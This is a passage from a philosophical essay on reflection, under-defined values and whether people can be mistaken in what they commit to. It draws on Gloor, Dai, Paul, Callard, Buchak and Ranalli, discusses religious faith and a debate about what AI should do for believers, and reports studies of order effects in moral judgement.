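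In his terms, a reflection procedure consists of such an environment and a strategy for using it. Someone with a conservative strategy starts with convictions, which are views she is confident she will keep and guards against unwanted change. Someone with an open-minded strategy tries to learn as much as possible before forming convictions. Most people fall somewhere in between, and a person can be conservative about one question and open-minded about another. For example, she might be sure that she wants to help others but have no idea whether creating new happy people would count as helping.

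Gloor thinks an open mind is clearly right for anyone who doesn't yet understand her options. But he argues that nobody can keep a completely open mind to the end, because the procedure has to produce an answer. If realism is true, a person should commit once she knows enough to see which answer is correct. If it is false, she may know everything relevant and still find several answers acceptable, or still worry that she is reasoning in the wrong way. More time would give her more to consider, but it might not make the choice feel less arbitrary.

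She also has to make choices before she can start. She could reflect alone and risk loneliness, or bring friends whose values might influence hers. She could let the adviser enhance her mind, but she might not trust the person she would become. Gloor points out that nobody in the house by the lake would be poor or ill. Some people build their lives around helping others because the need is urgent, and they might never do so where nothing was urgent.

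Gloor concludes that someone who can be trusted to make these choices can also be trusted to form some convictions about what to value. Their judgement about values may even be more reliable, since they are more used to ordinary moral questions than to designing experiments on copies of themselves.

His argument shows that a completely open mind is impossible, but some commitments are much easier to undo than others. If Marta decides to hear the best case for both essays before making up her mind, she can drop that rule next week. If she decides that strangers don't matter and starts guarding that view, she may never notice what is wrong with it. Gloor advises almost everyone against both extremes and sees strong arguments for staying at least moderately open-minded.

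### Values that the facts leave unsettled

A person's values are under-defined, in Gloor's sense, when the facts about her don't single out one set of values as hers. He describes two ways her reflection could then end. She might finish and still favour none of the options. Or, like Marta with her two essays, she might become confident in different values depending on small differences in how she reflected, and never suspect that her values were under-defined.

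Gloor compares doing good to being physically fit. Someone who sets out to become as fit as possible learns that marathon runners and sprinters are fit in different ways, and that nothing makes one of them the ideal. She may not mind which she resembles, or she may train wholeheartedly for marathons without thinking sprinters are confused. Gloor thinks there are likewise several defensible accounts of what it is to do good impartially, and many indefensible ones. In comments on the LessWrong post *Reminder* in 2025, he summed up his position as "morality is real but under-defined".

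Gloor argues that a person can have reason to build her life around one account of doing good while admitting that others are just as defensible, because her commitment never depended on everyone agreeing with her. If the thought of a drowning child moved her to help people, she cares about the people, and she still will when she learns that other careful thinkers have different priorities. Their disagreement should worry her only if it is evidence that she has made a mistake, which it would be if realism were true. This argument works well for the concern she started with. It helps less with questions far from that concern, such as whether to create new people. The thought of a drowning child gives her no guidance there, and if no answer appeals to her, she has no conviction to defend.

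Under-defined values need not be a problem, since the unsettled part often makes no difference to what a person does, and she may be content to leave it unsettled. Gloor thinks they are a problem when she would have reflected differently if she had understood her situation. His example is a believer in moral realism who avoids forming opinions wherever equally informed people disagree. If she learned that realism was probably false, and that her values might therefore stay under-defined, she might start making up her mind. She had gone wrong by her own standards because a false belief about the nature of value had shaped how she reflected, even though there was no correct conclusion for her to miss.

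### Reasons for committing early

Gloor thinks his own changes of mind have mostly been progress, because he made them in response to arguments and to intuitions he still holds deeply. An anti-realist can therefore be wrong about her values in a sense that matters to her, even though no standard applies to everyone. Gloor also lists good and bad reasons for forming convictions early.

The bad reasons are:

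- She thinks that, if anti-realism is true, she can't be wrong about her values in any sense relevant to her.
- She thinks that a rational agent must have precise and complete preferences, so she finds under-defined values unacceptable.

The good reasons are:

- She can't help being convinced, and she has a solid grasp of the alternatives. One sign of this is that she could argue for a rival view so well that its supporters would take her for one of them.
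- She doubts that she could protect herself from unwanted changes of opinion during a long period of reflection, and her present views feel too important to risk.

People can also put off committing themselves for bad reasons. Some have never practised forming moral views, take their lack of conviction as a sign that they aren't ready, and so never start. Others distrust their own reasoning merely because other people have different intuitions, or assume without much thought that nothing matters unless realism is true. Gloor thinks people can reasonably wait if they have tried to reach a view and are still unsure, or if they expect science and philosophy to change how they see their options.

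Fear of unwanted change is easier to misuse than the other good reason for committing early. A person with badly mistaken views may fear losing them as much as a person with sound views does. Other people can test whether she understands the alternatives, but it is much harder to test whether the changes she fears would be for the worse. Her fear is a better reason for committing early if she has also shown that she understands the alternatives.

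### Dai's objection

Wei Dai, commenting on Gloor's post, asked how it could be right or safe to form moral convictions while he was confused about so much that bears on them, including the nature of consciousness. He thought technology might one day make him more intelligent and let him think of many new arguments, and he was reluctant to form convictions before then. He also didn't see how he could form one, since a persuasive argument might later change his mind. He could prevent this only by shutting out such arguments, which he thought might damage his whole system of beliefs.

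Gloor replied that he meant something much weaker. For him, having a conviction means little more than being very confident that one won't change one's mind, and caring about not changing it for reasons one would reject. He compared this with his expectation that he will never like beetroot. If he joined a community where liking beetroot was fashionable and peer pressure gave him a taste for it, that would be no great loss. He would mind far more if his moral convictions changed in the same way, though he would remain open to changing them through a process he endorsed.

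He agreed with Dai that people like the two of them should wait before deciding about consciousness, because most people, and perhaps everyone, are still confused about it and the question doesn't seem urgent. But he thought some other questions were ready to be decided. His clearest example was whether to pursue self-oriented goals, devote one's life to altruism, or do some of each. Everyone has to choose eventually, and few questions are more urgent. The difficulty also has little to do with complicated philosophy or future technology.

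Gloor allows that a person could still miss something important. She might find Peter Singer's argument about famine relief unexpectedly compelling, or, if she is unusually privileged, have no idea how hard other people's lives can be. But she can read the argument and get to know people with harder lives now, without waiting for a superintelligent adviser.

This is a good answer to the suggestion that no moral conviction is safe yet, but the two questions are not entirely separate. Someone who devotes her life to others has to decide who counts, and whether insects do may depend on whether they are conscious. She can settle on altruism now only if she leaves it partly open whom she should help.

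In 2025 Dai pressed Gloor on why he would not wait. Dai said people might one day be able to find out what they would conclude if they adopted a set of assumptions and thought about a topic for a hundred years. He asked whether Gloor would advise someone of average intelligence, or someone living a thousand years ago, to settle on fixed basic assumptions about how to reason. If not, Dai argued, Gloor should not do so either.

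Gloor said that some areas of philosophy already seemed clear to him, and asked in return what Dai would do if a much more intelligent version of Dai saw more considerations and still found the whole picture disorienting. Waiting also has drawbacks. Gloor doubted that he would have put as much energy into ethics, or come up with as many important considerations, if he had stayed uncertain about his values. He added that forming a conviction may feel more like discovering who one is than making a careful choice.

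Dai's comparison is hard to dismiss, because many people a thousand years ago must also have found some questions perfectly clear. Gloor's point about energy is a good reason to act on a view and spend years developing it, but a weaker reason to guard it, since a scientist can work on a hypothesis for decades and still give it up when the evidence contradicts it. The feeling of discovering a value also does not show that the value was there all along. A person may discover that she has become committed to something even though nothing about her a year earlier determined that she would.

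### Transformative experience

People also acquire new values through experience. Paul (2019) imagines that you are invited to become a vampire, and a friend explains that you can know what it is like only once you have become one. You therefore can't compare the two lives by imagining them, and Paul asks whether you should make an irreversible choice on the evidence you have.

The philosopher L. A. Paul set out this problem in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes what she cares about. Having a child can be both, so a woman deciding whether to have one may not know what being a parent would be like for her or what she would want once she became one.

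Paul proposes that people should make such choices based on whether they want to discover who they will become (quoted in The Marginalian, 2017). She also says that even choices that lead to hardship bring revelation (quoted in Rushton, *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*).

Suppose a woman who never wanted children has one, loves being a mother, and says that she used to be wrong about what she wanted. She may be right. If she had avoided parenthood because she expected it to bore her, and it doesn't, her earlier want rested on a false belief. But suppose she had wanted quiet and independence for their own sake, and motherhood has made her stop caring about them. Then she has changed, and being glad of the change doesn't show that she was mistaken before. She now prefers her new life by standards that motherhood gave her, and she might have been equally glad if she had stayed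 childless. To show that she had been mistaken, she would need a standard that she accepted both before and after having the child.

Experiences can also change people for the worse. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) observes that some people come out of a war much kinder and others much more callous. A recruit who wanted to discover who he would become will find out either way, so Paul's proposal doesn't explain why he should hope for one result and dread the other. He can explain it if he already values kindness. By that standard, the later, callous self has gone wrong, even if he has no regrets.

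### Aspiration

The would-be vampire makes one decision and then the change happens to her. The philosopher Agnes Callard is more interested in changes that people work at. In *Aspiration*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast she hosts with the economist Robin Hanson, she describes aspiration as a rational process in which someone comes over time to value something new for its own sake.

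Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition, in which people pursue something they already value, such as money. She also distinguishes it from what she calls self-cultivation, as when someone tries to enjoy exercise for the sake of her health. The student who wants a medical career for its social standing is ambitious. She would be aspiring if she dimly sensed something worthwhile in caring for patients and hoped to understand it better by caring for them.

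Callard expects an aspirant to be somewhat inarticulate about what she is after, since she doesn't fully grasp it yet. People who have finished aspiring can usually explain what they love. A person learning to appreciate classical music tries to like it by doing her best to notice what is valuable in it, rather than just listening and waiting to see if she enjoys it.

Hanson doubts that the music lover's values have to change for this to happen. He imagines being sure that he dislikes mushrooms, then enjoying a lasagne with a few in it, then a mushroom sauce, and finally a plate of mushrooms. He has to admit that he likes them, and he would have liked them 12 years earlier if he had tried them. The music lover may likewise have found a taste she always had.

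Callard replies that, in a trivial sense, people always had the potential for anything they later do. She compares learning to value something with learning geometry. A pupil who learns that the diagonal of a square is the side of another square with twice the area has learned some geometry. It would be odd for him to say he had discovered that he was always the sort of person who thought so. She thinks people can learn values in a similar way, and that this differs from looking inward to find out what they already value.

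Hanson isn't convinced that the difference matters much, but the difference affects whether the earlier self was wrong. In his example, he had a false belief about his own tastes. On Callard's account, the beginner who doesn't yet love music for its own sake is ignorant of something worth valuing, much as the pupil was ignorant of geometry, but she isn't mistaken about her own tastes.

The comparison with learning geometry works only if there is something to learn. A pupil can check a proof, but when a person comes home from Paris and speaks eloquently about its beauty, there is no similar way to check whether she has seen something she used to miss or has talked herself into admiring it. A realist can take the comparison literally. An anti-realist has to explain why acquiring the new value still counts as learning, perhaps by appealing to standards that the aspirant had from the start.

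Callard allows that aspiration can go wrong. Someone may be so determined to see the value in a field, or in another person, that she keeps trying without making progress. In romance, people who want to be in love sometimes tell themselves that they are. Such a person is wrong about what she wants now, whatever she comes to feel later.

### Whether a decision about values can be a mistake

Gloor thinks a person can choose the wrong values, even if committing herself to them is what makes them her own. He gives the example of a 14-year-old who reads just one book and adopts the philosophy of Ayn Rand, a novelist who defended selfishness as a virtue. Gloor thinks the teenager is making a philosophical mistake. Judging by his list of reasons, this is because someone who has read one book probably has a poor grasp of the alternatives.

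The best defence of Gloor's view is that a commitment can settle only what is still open after a person has understood her options. Her decision may therefore be a mistake because she misunderstood the options or relied on another false belief. It may also result from an influence she would reject if she noticed it, such as a wish to fit in.

Sometimes deciding what to want doesn't change what a person wants. Frankfurt argued that people can't choose what they cannot help caring about, and Gloor agrees that forming convictions is not entirely voluntary. Marta might declare that her brother matters no more to her than anyone else, then find out this is false when he falls seriously ill.

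But suppose she understands both outlooks, has noticed what influenced her, decides to put her brother first, and stays committed to that decision. A realist can still say that she is wrong. On Gloor's view, if her values really were under-defined on this point, neither choice would have been a mistake.

A mistake is harder to identify when someone chooses her standards along with her values. Suppose the confident thinker commits to her moral theory and to a rule that only people who accept the theory are competent to criticise it. By that rule, nobody can show that she chose badly. But we can still judge her decision by the standards she had when she made it. If she would have rejected such a rule in a rival's theory, she was wrong to adopt it for her own.

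This reply won't work against someone who never had a standard that the rule violates. Gloor could still think her values are terrible and try to stop her from acting on them, but as an anti-realist he would have no grounds for saying she is mistaken about what she wants.

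## What religious commitment shows about mistaken wants

The believer who asks for permanent protection of her faith wants several things, and she could be right about some and wrong about others. She wants to follow certain rules because God commands them, to live a religious life for its own sake, and never to lose her faith. A sceptic who tells her that her values are mistaken has to say which of these wants he means.

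### Three wants in one commitment

Her want to follow the rules is derivative. Suppose she fasts on certain days because she believes that God commands it. If no God exists, her want rests on a false premise, like the wish to drink from the bottle of petrol. She might keep fasting for her health, but she would then be acting on a different want.

Even if God exists, the believer may be mistaken, because she also has to be right about what God commands. The classic difficulty is the story in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. *The Father of Faith Rationally Reconstructed* (Durham, 2022) discusses a tension in how people judge this story. They may think Abraham was justified in being ready to obey, but that a father today could not be justified in believing God had told him to do the same. Someone who judges today's father this way already accepts that a devout person can be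 wrong about God's will.

Whether she is wrong to want the religious life for its own sake depends on what she values in it. Her love of God would be an unstable end if no God exists. But she may also value singing with other people, or keeping one day a week free of work, for their own sake. She could keep these wants after losing her belief, and nothing would show they had been mistaken unless they were wrong by some standard independent of her.

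If a believer's religion is true, no discovery about God's existence can undermine her love for God. She could still be misreading herself, for example if what she really enjoys is her congregation's approval.

The third want, never to lose her faith, concerns her own beliefs and wants. She may want to keep her faith because it is true, or whether or not it is true. To find out which, a friend could ask whether she would still want to keep it if her religion were false. If she says no, the procedure doesn't match her want, because it would keep her faithful either way. She may reply that this doesn't matter, since she is sure her religion is true. But then her request is only as well founded as her confidence, and the procedure would leave her unable to find out if that confidence was misplaced.

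Permanent protection could be a mistake even if her religion is true, because it might keep out insight along with bad arguments. Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who observed that religious ethics has commonly called for people to be humble, "teachable" and open to correction, even about important religious beliefs. She could belong to the right religion and still misunderstand it, and if the procedure made her present understanding permanent, it would preserve the misunderstanding too.

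### Commitments that nobody examines

The believer has thought about her faith, approves of it, and is willing to give up some future freedom to protect it. Her endorsement seems about as sincere as one can be, but Wei Dai's comments on how people form their values give a reason to doubt that sincerity is enough.

Dai doubts the common hope that reflection will rid people of false beliefs that distort their values. He thinks people hold many of these beliefs as part of a competition for status, rather than by innocent mistake. In *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, he blames the same competition for the flesh broth and other extremes of filial piety in China.

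Dai thinks the same competition gives people a motive to avoid scrutiny of their values. Someone who goes to church constantly and avoids sceptics strengthens her own belief and shows everyone how firm it is. He asks what such people will do if AI can make a belief permanent. They might compete for status by asking their AI systems to do it.

One can argue from these comments against relying on the believer's endorsement. If she reflected in a community that admires firmness and looks down on doubt, she would probably have endorsed her faith whether or not it was well founded. Her endorsement is therefore weak evidence that it is well founded, however sincere she is.

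This doesn't show that she is mistaken, because people can hold true beliefs for bad reasons. The argument also applies to sceptics. In some circles people gain status by questioning things and spotting other people's biases, and a sceptic who reflects there will probably endorse his scepticism. Dai partly admits this. He suggests that the careful, sceptical kind of philosophy he practises may exist only in English-speaking countries, as a historical accident. He says most people learn a philosophy when they are young and don't question it. But he doesn't explain why the habit of questioning should be free of the competition he sees elsewhere.

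His Chinese example also covers several different errors. A son who cut his flesh because he thought the broth would cure his mother had a false belief about medicine. A second son, who did it for the neighbours' admiration while telling himself it was for her, misread his own motives. A third might have known the broth was useless and wanted to show limitless devotion for its own sake. We can say he made a mistake only if we have a standard for what is worth wanting. Competition for status might explain what all three sons did, but we can't tell from that explanation what kind of error any of them made, or whether the third made one.

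The believer can partly check whether Dai's account fits her by imagining that nobody will ever know she had the procedure and that her congregation will treat her as before. If she no longer wants it, status mattered to her more than she thought. If she wants it just as much, the account fits her less well, though she may have absorbed her community's standards so thoroughly that she applies them even when she is alone.

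### Committing before all the evidence is in

The best defence of the believer comes from Lara Buchak, a philosopher who works on decision theory and on religion. Sceptics often assume that faith means believing more firmly than the evidence allows. Buchak rejects this and ties faith to action. On her account, a person has faith in a claim, expressed by some act, if she meets three conditions:

- She performs the act.
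- The act is a risk for her, because it is better than some alternative if the claim is true and worse if it is false.
- She prefers to commit herself to the act before looking at further evidence, rather than wait and then decide.

A man who has faith in his wife's fidelity does not hire a private investigator. If he finds an envelope that he knows contains evidence of whether she has been faithful, he does not open it to decide whether to stay. In another of Buchak's examples, Ann and Erin are both 90 per cent sure that Dan can keep a secret. Ann tells him one without checking, while Erin first asks a third person whether he is reliable and then tells him one. Only Ann shows faith in him, although both women have the same evidence, confidence and stakes.

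A person with this kind of faith can believe exactly what the evidence supports, but ignoring further evidence may still seem foolish. Standard decision theory contains a theorem that free evidence never makes a decision worse on average. Buchak accepts the theorem and looks for cases in which its assumptions fail.

One such case is a decision where waiting means losing something. Buchak imagines someone deciding whether to become a monk. She gives the monastic life a value of 10 if God exists and 0 if God does not, and an ordinary life a value of 1 either way. On these figures, he should enter the monastery if he thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that God exists. If an ordinary life were worth 7, he would need to be more than 70 per cent sure. Suppose he is sure enough but wants to investigate for a few more years. If God exists, he loses those years of religious life. He might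 also find misleading evidence strong enough to put him off, and so miss the better life altogether. Buchak concludes that he may be right to stop looking if he is already confident, delay would mean a serious loss, and any evidence against God's existence is likely to be inconclusive.

Her second case relies on the claim that, contrary to standard theory, a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a choice. It works even if delay does no harm. *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence* (Buchak 2017) gives the example of Mary, who is choosing a business partner. She is 90 per cent sure that her old colleague Andy is innocent of fraud, but investigators are about to report on him. A partnership with Andy is worth 9 if he is innocent and −1 if he is guilty, while a partnership with Bob is worth 7 whatever happens. Mary thinks there is a 12 per cent chance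 that the investigators will blame Andy. If they do, her confidence in his innocence will fall to 83 per cent, and she will prefer Bob.

| Mary's choice | Report clears Andy, who is innocent (80%) | Report clears Andy, who is guilty (8%) | Report blames Andy, who is innocent (10%) | Report blames Andy, who is guilty (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to Andy now | 9 | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| Choose Bob | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
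| Wait for the report | 9 | −1 | 7 | 7 |

To represent Mary's caution, Buchak starts with the worst result of each option and then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability. If Mary commits to Andy now, the worst result is −1 and she has a 90 per cent chance of getting 10 more, so committing is worth −1 + 0.9² × 10, or 7.1. If she waits, she has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least 7 and an 80 per cent chance of getting 9, so waiting is worth −1 + 0.92² × 8 + 0.8² × 2, or about 7.05. Choosing Bob is worth 7. Mary does best to commit now, even though the report is free. If the report points to Andy's guilt, she would leave him, although he would still be five times as likely to be innocent as guilty.

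The margin is small, and it disappears if Mary simply averages the possible outcomes. She would then still prefer Andy, by about 7.3 to 7, after reading a report that blamed him, so reading it would neither help nor harm her. Someone who thinks Mary's kind of caution is irrational can therefore reject this example and still accept the argument about the disadvantages of delay.

Buchak thinks faith matters most in long projects, such as a marriage or life in a convent. Over decades, even a worthwhile project will meet discouraging evidence, and someone who reconsiders it after every setback may never complete it. Suppose Mary has committed herself to Andy and then sees a report that blames him. She now wants to leave, although her earlier self wanted her to stay in exactly this situation. The later Mary has more evidence, but that evidence may be misleading. Buchak says there is "no view from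 nowhere" from which to judge which Mary is better placed to decide. A religious believer can say the same about herself and the doubter she might become.

The believer can also appeal to the authority of her tradition. Buchak argues in *Faith and Rational Deference to Authority* that it can be rational to defer to an authority even when its pronouncement goes against one's own reasoning. A shorter summary of the paper gives religious traditions, experts and personal advisers as typical examples of such authorities. A patient who can't follow her doctor's reasoning may still be wise to take the medicine. The comparison helps the believer only if she has good grounds for trusting her tradition, and a sceptic will say she refuses to reconsider whether she does.

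### Being too ready to follow an argument

Another defence starts from personal relationships. In *An Ethics of Philosophical Belief*, Ranalli imagines Sarah, who believes that her partner Clara loves her. Sarah reads a philosophy paper arguing that love does not exist, can find no fault in the argument, and stops believing that Clara loves her. A few days later she reads a rebuttal and believes it again. Ranalli thinks Clara would be right to feel wronged, both by Sarah's loss of confidence and by the way she recovered it. Sarah is "too Socratic", because what she believes about the person she lives with depends on the latest journal article she has read.

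Ranalli concludes that people may set aside theoretical arguments against their deepest personal convictions. He confines the argument to beliefs about close relationships but allows that others may want to extend it. A believer who thinks of God as someone who loves her could say that years of prayer have given her the same kind of reason to ignore arguments against God's existence. The obvious difference is that people in a close relationship can talk to each other, and nobody doubts that the other person exists.

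The permission also has limits. Ranalli admits that someone who uses it may be irrational as far as evidence goes, but thinks that people sometimes shouldn't care very much about that. The permission covers only the kind of argument found in academic books and lectures. It doesn't allow Sarah to ignore Clara if Clara says that she no longer loves her, or a bigot to ignore what oppressed people report about their own lives. So if the permission covers religion, a believer could set aside an argument about the origin of the universe but would have to listen to people whom her church had harmed.

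Neither Ranalli nor Buchak defends permanent protection against doubt. In Buchak's theory, Mary commits herself to an act, but her confidence in Andy still rises and falls with the evidence, and conclusive evidence of his guilt should end the partnership. The believer wants protection that would hold even against a doubt she found convincing. If the procedure made her certain, it might not even preserve her faith, because on Buchak's account an act of faith must feel risky to the person who performs it. Buchak mentions that someone could still use the word "faith" for a person who began with faith and later became certain. But the believer's best arguments support making vows, which have consequences if she breaks them, much better than they support making herself unable to doubt.

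### Whether any test is neutral

The believer may answer that she needs more than vows, because sceptical reflection would corrupt her judgement. Years among people who think faith naive could change which arguments she finds convincing, just as Carlsmith's imaginary novel turns altruists into egoists without giving them any false information. She would then accept the doubts only because she had changed. The sceptic can say something similar about the believer's childhood in a devout family, which taught her to find certain objections shallow. Each can explain the other's confidence, but each explanation relies on a view about which influences improve people's judgement.

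In *Crisis of Faith*, Yudkowsky proposes a test meant to apply to both sides. He asks how someone could doubt a cherished belief in a way that would lead her to give it up if it were false and keep it if it were true. He recommends setting aside several quiet hours, after a day's rest, and looking for the belief's weakest points instead of rehearsing good answers to familiar objections. The test is for beliefs that a person has held for a long time, has made sacrifices for, and would find painful to lose. Yudkowsky stresses that these warning signs don't show that a belief is false, and that Richard Dawkins's belief in evolution has the same ones as the Pope's Catholicism.

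Yudkowsky is not neutral about religion, which he considers an error that a child could see through, but he holds sceptics to the same rule. Many sceptics would tell the believer to apply Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better, and see that she doesn't need God to explain anything. Yudkowsky answers that this is the sceptic's own stock reply, and that the sceptic's friends approve of it just as the believer's friends approve of saying that God's ways are mysterious. A sceptic who wants her to question whether faith is a good reason for believing something must put the same effort into questioning Occam's razor.

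Even this test is harder for the believer to accept than for the sceptic, because she has to treat God's existence as a hypothesis, which some religious people regard as a failure of faith. In the Gospel story, Thomas asks to put his hand in the wound in Jesus's side before he will believe in the resurrection, and Christians remember him as the doubter. The believer could propose a different test, in which the sceptic prays every day for a year and sees whether he comes to know God. He might object that a year of prayer would make anyone more inclined to believe, but she could reply that his hours of systematic doubt would make anyone less inclined to.

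They could each take both tests, but then the order might matter, as it did with Marta's essays. They would do better to look for questions where they already agree on what counts as evidence. If her faith relies on a document, they can ask historians when it was written. If she thinks people who leave her church always end up miserable, they can find some who left. Such facts may show that a particular want rests on a false belief, though they won't settle whether God exists.

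The believer can also ask whether she would approve of the same protection for a member of a rival religion who is just as sure as she is. She may say no, because that religion is false. But the rival would say the same about hers, and the procedure would work equally well on both of them. The sceptic must likewise ask whether he would accept an offer to make him permanently immune to religious conversion. If he would, he has no principled objection to her request. These questions can't settle which of them is right about God, but they can show whether a person wants an exemption from a rule that she applies to others.

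### What people keep when they leave a religion

The believer has reason to fear losing her faith. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller cites American figures from 2017 in which 38 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 had no religious affiliation, compared with 12 per cent of those over 65. Some of the younger group will have left a childhood religion, though others never had one. Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues write in *Religious residue* that more than a billion people worldwide report no religious affiliation, and that this number also includes both people who left a religion and people who never belonged to one.

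Three studies with nationally representative samples from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong compared people who were currently, formerly and never religious. The researchers found evidence of what they call a religious residue, meaning that some religious ways of thinking and behaving persist after people stop identifying as religious. For example, people who had left their religion tended to keep volunteering.

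The believer wants to live a religious life for its own sake. If caring for others is part of what she values in that life, this finding suggests she might keep that value without her faith. The finding also counts against the common opinion that belief in God is necessary to be moral and have good values. Researchers writing for Religion News Service cite a 2019 survey in which 44 per cent of Americans, and 45 per cent of people across 34 countries, held this opinion. If it were true, we would expect people to become less helpful when they stopped believing.

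The British Psychological Society's digest raises a doubt about the volunteering result. Many people who have never been religious also volunteer, and volunteering may be an important part of someone's identity apart from their religion. If such a person kept volunteering after leaving her church, that wouldn't show that her religion had given her the habit.

Other work has looked for a religious residue in what people buy and fear after leaving religion. *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously* (DeWall and Van Tongeren) reports three studies with 2,214 participants in total. The results supported the hypothesis that people who have left religion have a stronger preference for religious products than people who were never religious. *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) examines negative religious beliefs that persist after people leave.

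These lingering beliefs complicate the argument from volunteering. The main studies sort people by whether they identify as religious, but a man who no longer calls himself a Christian may still half believe in hell. If he still gives to charity, it is hard to tell whether he would do so without the beliefs he has kept. Keeping a want also doesn't mean endorsing it. Someone may be glad that she still cares about strangers but wish she could stop fearing the devil.

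The studies give some reason to think that if the believer lost her faith, some of what she values in her present life would survive. But they give her little reassurance about her love of God, which is probably what she most wants to protect.

### What AI should do for believers

Miller cited the American figures in an argument about AI alignment. He is an atheist, but he thinks alignment researchers neglect religion. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, who try to do good as effectively as possible and often work on AI safety, 86 per cent described themselves as atheist, agnostic or non-religious. Miller estimates that more than 80 per cent of all people are religious to some degree. He doesn't expect this to change soon, because birth rates are highest in very religious countries. He argues that if researchers want AI systems to serve human values, a large part of those values has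 to be religious.

He admits that some of these values would be very hard to serve. For a devout Christian or Muslim, getting to heaven may matter more than anything in this life, but an AI system can't observe who gets there, so it can't learn what works. A devout Buddhist may want help giving up strong preferences altogether, which is hard to reconcile with a system designed to satisfy preferences.

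Dai replied that he feared the opposite, that AI systems would blindly serve religious values and lock people into their current beliefs because those people seem to value faith. This would do great harm by the standards of more enlightened values. He suggested a remedy that he called half-baked. If people came to understand what good reasoning is, an AI system could encourage believers to reason well, and he expected that they would eventually abandon their false religious beliefs and the values that depend on them.

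Miller asked whether alignment means serving people's actual values or the idealized values that someone else would like them to have. If it means the latter, he said, it would be more honest to call AI a technology for moral conformity or political indoctrination.

Dai answered that teaching people to reason well is different from steering them towards a particular conclusion, for example about how to redistribute income. He called such teaching metaphilosophical paternalism, and thought it would be acceptable only after people thoroughly understood good reasoning, which he admitted they are far from doing. He thought they were unlikely to reach that understanding before AI systems matched human abilities, and expected institutions to use the systems for indoctrination instead.

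Miller agreed that gentle and unbiased help with reasoning would be wonderful, but he pointed out that religious people have their own ideas about good reasoning, and may put revelation above experiment and tradition above open-mindedness. This is a serious objection to Dai's remedy, because Dai had already said which beliefs good reasoning would remove. Someone who would accept the method only if it led away from religion is recommending a conclusion instead of a method. If Dai's method is neutral, he has to accept that it might turn some atheists into believers, and that an AI system should then encourage them to convert.

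It is unclear how common this danger is. Dai recalls that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano did not think many people would want AI to lock in their beliefs. Dai was puzzled that Christiano and others were so relaxed about it, but neither Dai nor Miller gave evidence of how many believers would ask for this.

Their two fears concern different wants. An AI system could remind the believer of her fasts, explain her scriptures and help her find a congregation without taking a view on whether God exists. This would serve the religious values that Miller thinks researchers neglect, and she could still change her mind. If the system granted her request for permanent protection, though, it would help her overrule every later version of herself, including one who understood her religion better. Refusing would override a sincere religious want, but the system could refuse without claiming to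 know what she really wants, which is the claim Berlin warned against, or deciding whether her religion is true.

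## When people trust their own philosophical reasoning too much

The confident thinker is a harder case than the believer, who wants protection from further reflection, so that a friend can see what to object to. The confident thinker enjoys reflection, reads her critics, and would drop her moral theory if someone showed her a flaw in it. She wants to bind the endowment to it now because she has looked for flaws for years and found none.

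Her search is good evidence only if she would have recognised a flaw when she met one. If years of work on the theory have skewed her sense of which arguments are good, she judged the objections with that same skewed sense, and she can't use it to check whether it is reliable. More reflection of the same kind may make things worse, since every objection she wrongly dismisses adds to her confidence.

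She wants to bind the endowment because she believes it is the right thing to do, so how much she should trust that desire depends on how much she should trust her reasoning.

### Order and wording

Moral philosophers often test their theories against judgements about imaginary cases, and the best known involve a runaway boxcar about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar but not pushing the man. One possible reason for the difference is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a merely foreseen side effect.

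Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave cases like these to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied the order. People who read a Push case first condemned the pushing and then tended to condemn the switching too. Those who read a Switch case first were more likely to accept the switching, but still condemned the pushing. Among the philosophers, 73 per cent rated the two cases alike when Push came first, but only 54 per cent did when Switch came first. The order affected the comparison groups about as much.

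At the end, when all the philosophers had read the same cases, they said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 per cent of those who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46 per cent of those who had read Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, favoured the same answer, the gap grew to 70 per cent against 28. Even among people with a doctorate in philosophy who specialised or claimed competence in ethics, the gap was 62 per cent against 29. Schwitzgebel suspects that some philosophers let the order sway their judgements and then chose a principle to justify them, much as people in the choice blindness experiments defended choices they had never made.

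Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, looked for conditions that would shrink these effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine how they would respond if the case were different or worded differently. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and took about twice as long as the rest.

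The extra thought made no detectable difference to the order effects. When Switch came first, 24 per cent of all respondents rated Push and Switch alike, compared with 45 per cent when Switch came second. The philosophers' ratings again shifted about as much as everyone else's.

The 2015 study also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease was expected to kill 800 people, and participants chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one in four chance of saving all 800. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79 per cent of philosophers took the gamble when the first version they saw described deaths, but only 32 per cent did when it described lives saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent.

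Perhaps some participants read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because the same wording should have had the same effect in the second scenario, where the pattern changed. They also expected experts to know the numbers were meant to be exact.

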